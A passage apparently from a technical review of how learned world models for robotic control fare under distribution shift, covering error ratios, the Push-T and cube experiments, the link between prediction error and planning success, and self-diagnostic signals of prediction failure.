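| Push the block away from its usual goal | yes | 52 | 92.7 | 81.3 |
| Place the block on its goal, turned the opposite way | yes | 476 | 92.7 | 70.7 |
| Move an arm around a box | no | 1.5 | 74.0 | 92.0 |
| Pull a peg out instead of inserting it | yes | 54 | 74.0 | 16.7 |
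| Move a gripper without touching the cube | no | 14 | 30.0 | 95.3 |
| Grasp the cube by opposite edges | yes | 940 | 30.0 | 18.7 |

Since E_Q[ℓ] is at most C·E_P[ℓ], each of these measured error ratios is a lower limit on the concentration coefficient C, apart from sampling error. For the edge grasp, a second model gives a ratio of 1,026, so C is at least about 1,000 for a shift in which each variable passed its own test. An engineer who checks sensor ranges one by one would have no warning of the shift.

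But the ratio is a poor guide to how robust a model is. A third model, which generates its predictions from random noise, had an error ratio of only 0.58 on the edge grasp, mainly because its error on the training task was already 0.052, about a thousand times that of the other two. Multiplying each model's ratio by its training error gives edge-grasp errors of 0.053 and 0.046 for the first two models and 0.030 for the third.

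Tasks without contact mostly transferred well, as one would expect under a condition given by Nam and colleagues. They assume that within each regime, such as free motion or contact, each variable's next value depends on only a few of the current variables and actions. A model that has learned these dependencies needs data covering only those few inputs, not the full combination of variables and actions. Uehara and Sun's coefficient for factored systems is based on the same idea. When an agent moves freely, the position of a distant block is irrelevant, so only shift in the agent's position and action matters. During contact, the block's position and angle matter too, so the model needs data on the combinations that the experts avoided.

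Models that work from images did not always benefit. On Avoid-T, planning success fell from 84.7 to 27.3 per cent for one image-based model and from 74.0 to 11.3 per cent for another. A third model, which also learns to infer the action from two consecutive states, went from 84.7 to 85.3 per cent. The shift in the underlying states and actions is the same for all three, and for the true-state model that scored 100 per cent. No divergence between Q and P depends on the model, so none can predict such different outcomes. A bound also includes the training error, which can be low even for a model that ignores the action.

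### New starting points and new colours

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) also used the block-pushing task Push-T in *stable-worldmodel*, an open-source platform for testing world models. They trained all their models on the same expert recordings. For each planning problem, they took a start and a goal from one recorded trajectory, 25 steps apart. The planner then simulated 300 action sequences in the model in each of 30 rounds.

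With starts and goals from expert recordings, the best model, LeWorldModel, succeeded in 94 per cent of 50 trials. With starts and goals from a random policy, and the physics and appearance unchanged, it succeeded in 50.8 per cent. DINO-WM, which builds on a pretrained image encoder, fell from 92 to 20 per cent. The theory of occupancy shift predicts that a change in the visited states alone can cause such drops, but not that DINO-WM's would be so much larger.

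Maes and colleagues then varied one property at a time on the random-policy problems. LeWorldModel's success rate fell to between 6 and 32 per cent, and was lowest when the canvas colour changed. The success rate of another model, PLDM, also fell to 6 per cent with a new canvas colour, but was 52 per cent with a new agent shape, compared with 50.8 per cent without any change. The percentages measured after a change are all even numbers, which would fit runs of 50 trials, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large differences are hard to attribute to chance.

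Divergences are a poor guide to the effect of the colour changes, whether they are measured on images or on the true positions and angles. A canvas colour that never occurs in training gives a total variation of 1 and an infinite KL divergence on images, whether it is a slightly different white or a deep red. The divergence is zero on the true positions and angles, because the block moves in the same way on any canvas. LeWorldModel's success did depend on the colour. It stayed high near white and along a range of greens, and it collapsed towards strong reds, blues and purples. A more useful measure would lie between these extremes, and it would have to depend on what the model's image encoder does with colour.

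### Prediction error and planning success

Even a perfect estimate of the deployment error might not predict whether a plan will fail. Maes and colleagues compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans for LeWorldModel and PLDM, over 256 trajectories in each of four settings: expert training data, held-out expert data, random-policy data, and random-policy data with every property varied. The errors grew from one setting to the next, but within each setting the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

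Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, drive the failures. The overlap does not fully support that conclusion. Error and failure rise together across the four settings, so the error still helps predict how often plans fail in a setting, even if it does not predict whether a single plan will fail.

The mismatch is consistent with the simulation lemma, which guarantees an accurate return when the one-step total variation under Q is small but does not imply a bad plan when the error is large. A planner only needs the model to rank a good action sequence first. It can fail because of a single optimistic mistake among the 9,000 sequences it tries, and an error averaged over one trajectory may well miss that mistake. The error measured for these models is also a squared error between latent states, which has no fixed relation to total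 variation.

Nam and colleagues report similar results. In the cube environment, the transformer's error on the task without contact was 14 times its training-task error, yet planning success rose from 30 to 95.3 per cent. Moving a gripper through empty space is an easier problem, with many acceptable routes. In the two-room task, the image-based model DriftWorld predicted the new routes with about a hundredth of its usual error, but its planning success fell from 90 to 73.3 per cent. Prediction error matched planning success more closely in tasks with contact, where few action sequences work.

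### Changed physics

All of this assumes that T* stays the same. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) tests a Push-T model after rotating the action commands, so that the same command moves the agent in a different direction. The test used 100 trajectories of 300 steps each, from a fixed policy that moved the agent towards random targets, half of them spread over the whole arena and half near the block. The model predicted five latent states ahead from the actions taken.

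The average squared error was 0.105 under the original physics and 1.83 under the rotation, about 17 times as large. If the visited state-action pairs had been the same in both cases, every divergence between Q and P would have been zero. Adapting the model with recordings made under the new physics cut the error to 0.200, still about twice the original.

### Signals from the model itself

Another approach is to look for signs of error in the model's own output instead of comparing Q with P. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video-predicting world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and tested three signals. The first is how far a predicted latent state moves when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction changes during the last steps of generation, and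 the third is how much predictions differ between random seeds. None of them needs labels or extra training. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because motion inflates all three.

On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with the quality of the predicted video, measured as the improvement over repeating the last frame. The signals also detected failures better than the number of training frames per task, which is a crude estimate of the density of P. But the sequences came from tasks the model had trained on, so the correlation is not evidence about severe shifts.

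Hansen and Wang argue that these failures come mainly from poor coverage, and they tried to fix them by changing the data. In their recordings, the 20 tasks with the most frames supply 26 per cent of the total and the 20 with the fewest supply 0.7 per cent. A test that weights all 200 tasks equally gives those last 20 tasks 10 per cent, a density ratio of about 14. Further training with equal weight on each task improved the predicted video by 0.88 decibels, though some of that may come from the extra training alone. When two versions were trained for equally long and differed only in how the dynamics model sampled its data, the change in sampling accounted for 0.46 decibels.

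In their experiments on ten unseen tasks, better prediction again did not always mean better planning. Fine-tuning on 50 random-policy trajectories per task improved the model's predictions from 12.5 decibels worse than repeating the last frame to 2.7 decibels better, but the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. Data collected by searching for the model's own failures raised the score to 0.325, and expert data raised it to 0.362. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

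Ni and colleagues' method, which cuts a simulated flight short when its networks disagree too much, was among the best in 5 of 7 data sets of medium quality with moderate coverage, but in only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On one benchmark, its average score fell from 80.1 to 22.5 when flights stopped at the 90th percentile of disagreement on the recordings instead of the maximum. The stricter threshold reduced the error from the shift but exposed the method to a larger one, because the simulated flights became so short that it relied on its learned estimates of later rewards, which were far too high.

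The model's architecture also matters, even when the data and the shift are fixed. In one of Ni and colleagues' tests, predicted states diverged after about ten steps when the network lacked a layer that rescales its internal features, but stayed bounded when the layer was included.

Some related evidence comes from robot policies built on pretrained image and video generators. Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, collected 1,200 altered images of 40 reference scenes, with new lighting, backgrounds, camera angles or sensor noise but the same physical state. Before training any policy, they measured what share of the resulting change in each generator's internal features was in directions along which the features of the original scenes do not vary.

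Across nine generators, the average score ranged from 0.594 to 0.799, and the success rate of the finished policies ranged from 46.5 to 89.0 per cent. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82. A higher score does not guarantee a higher success rate. One generator with a score of 0.772 led to a success rate of 72.9 per cent, while another with a score of 0.746 led to 77.3 per cent. The experiments tested policies rather than dynamics models, and all the changes were visual. Unlike a divergence between Q and P, the score can distinguish between models facing the same shift, but it needs examples of the altered images.
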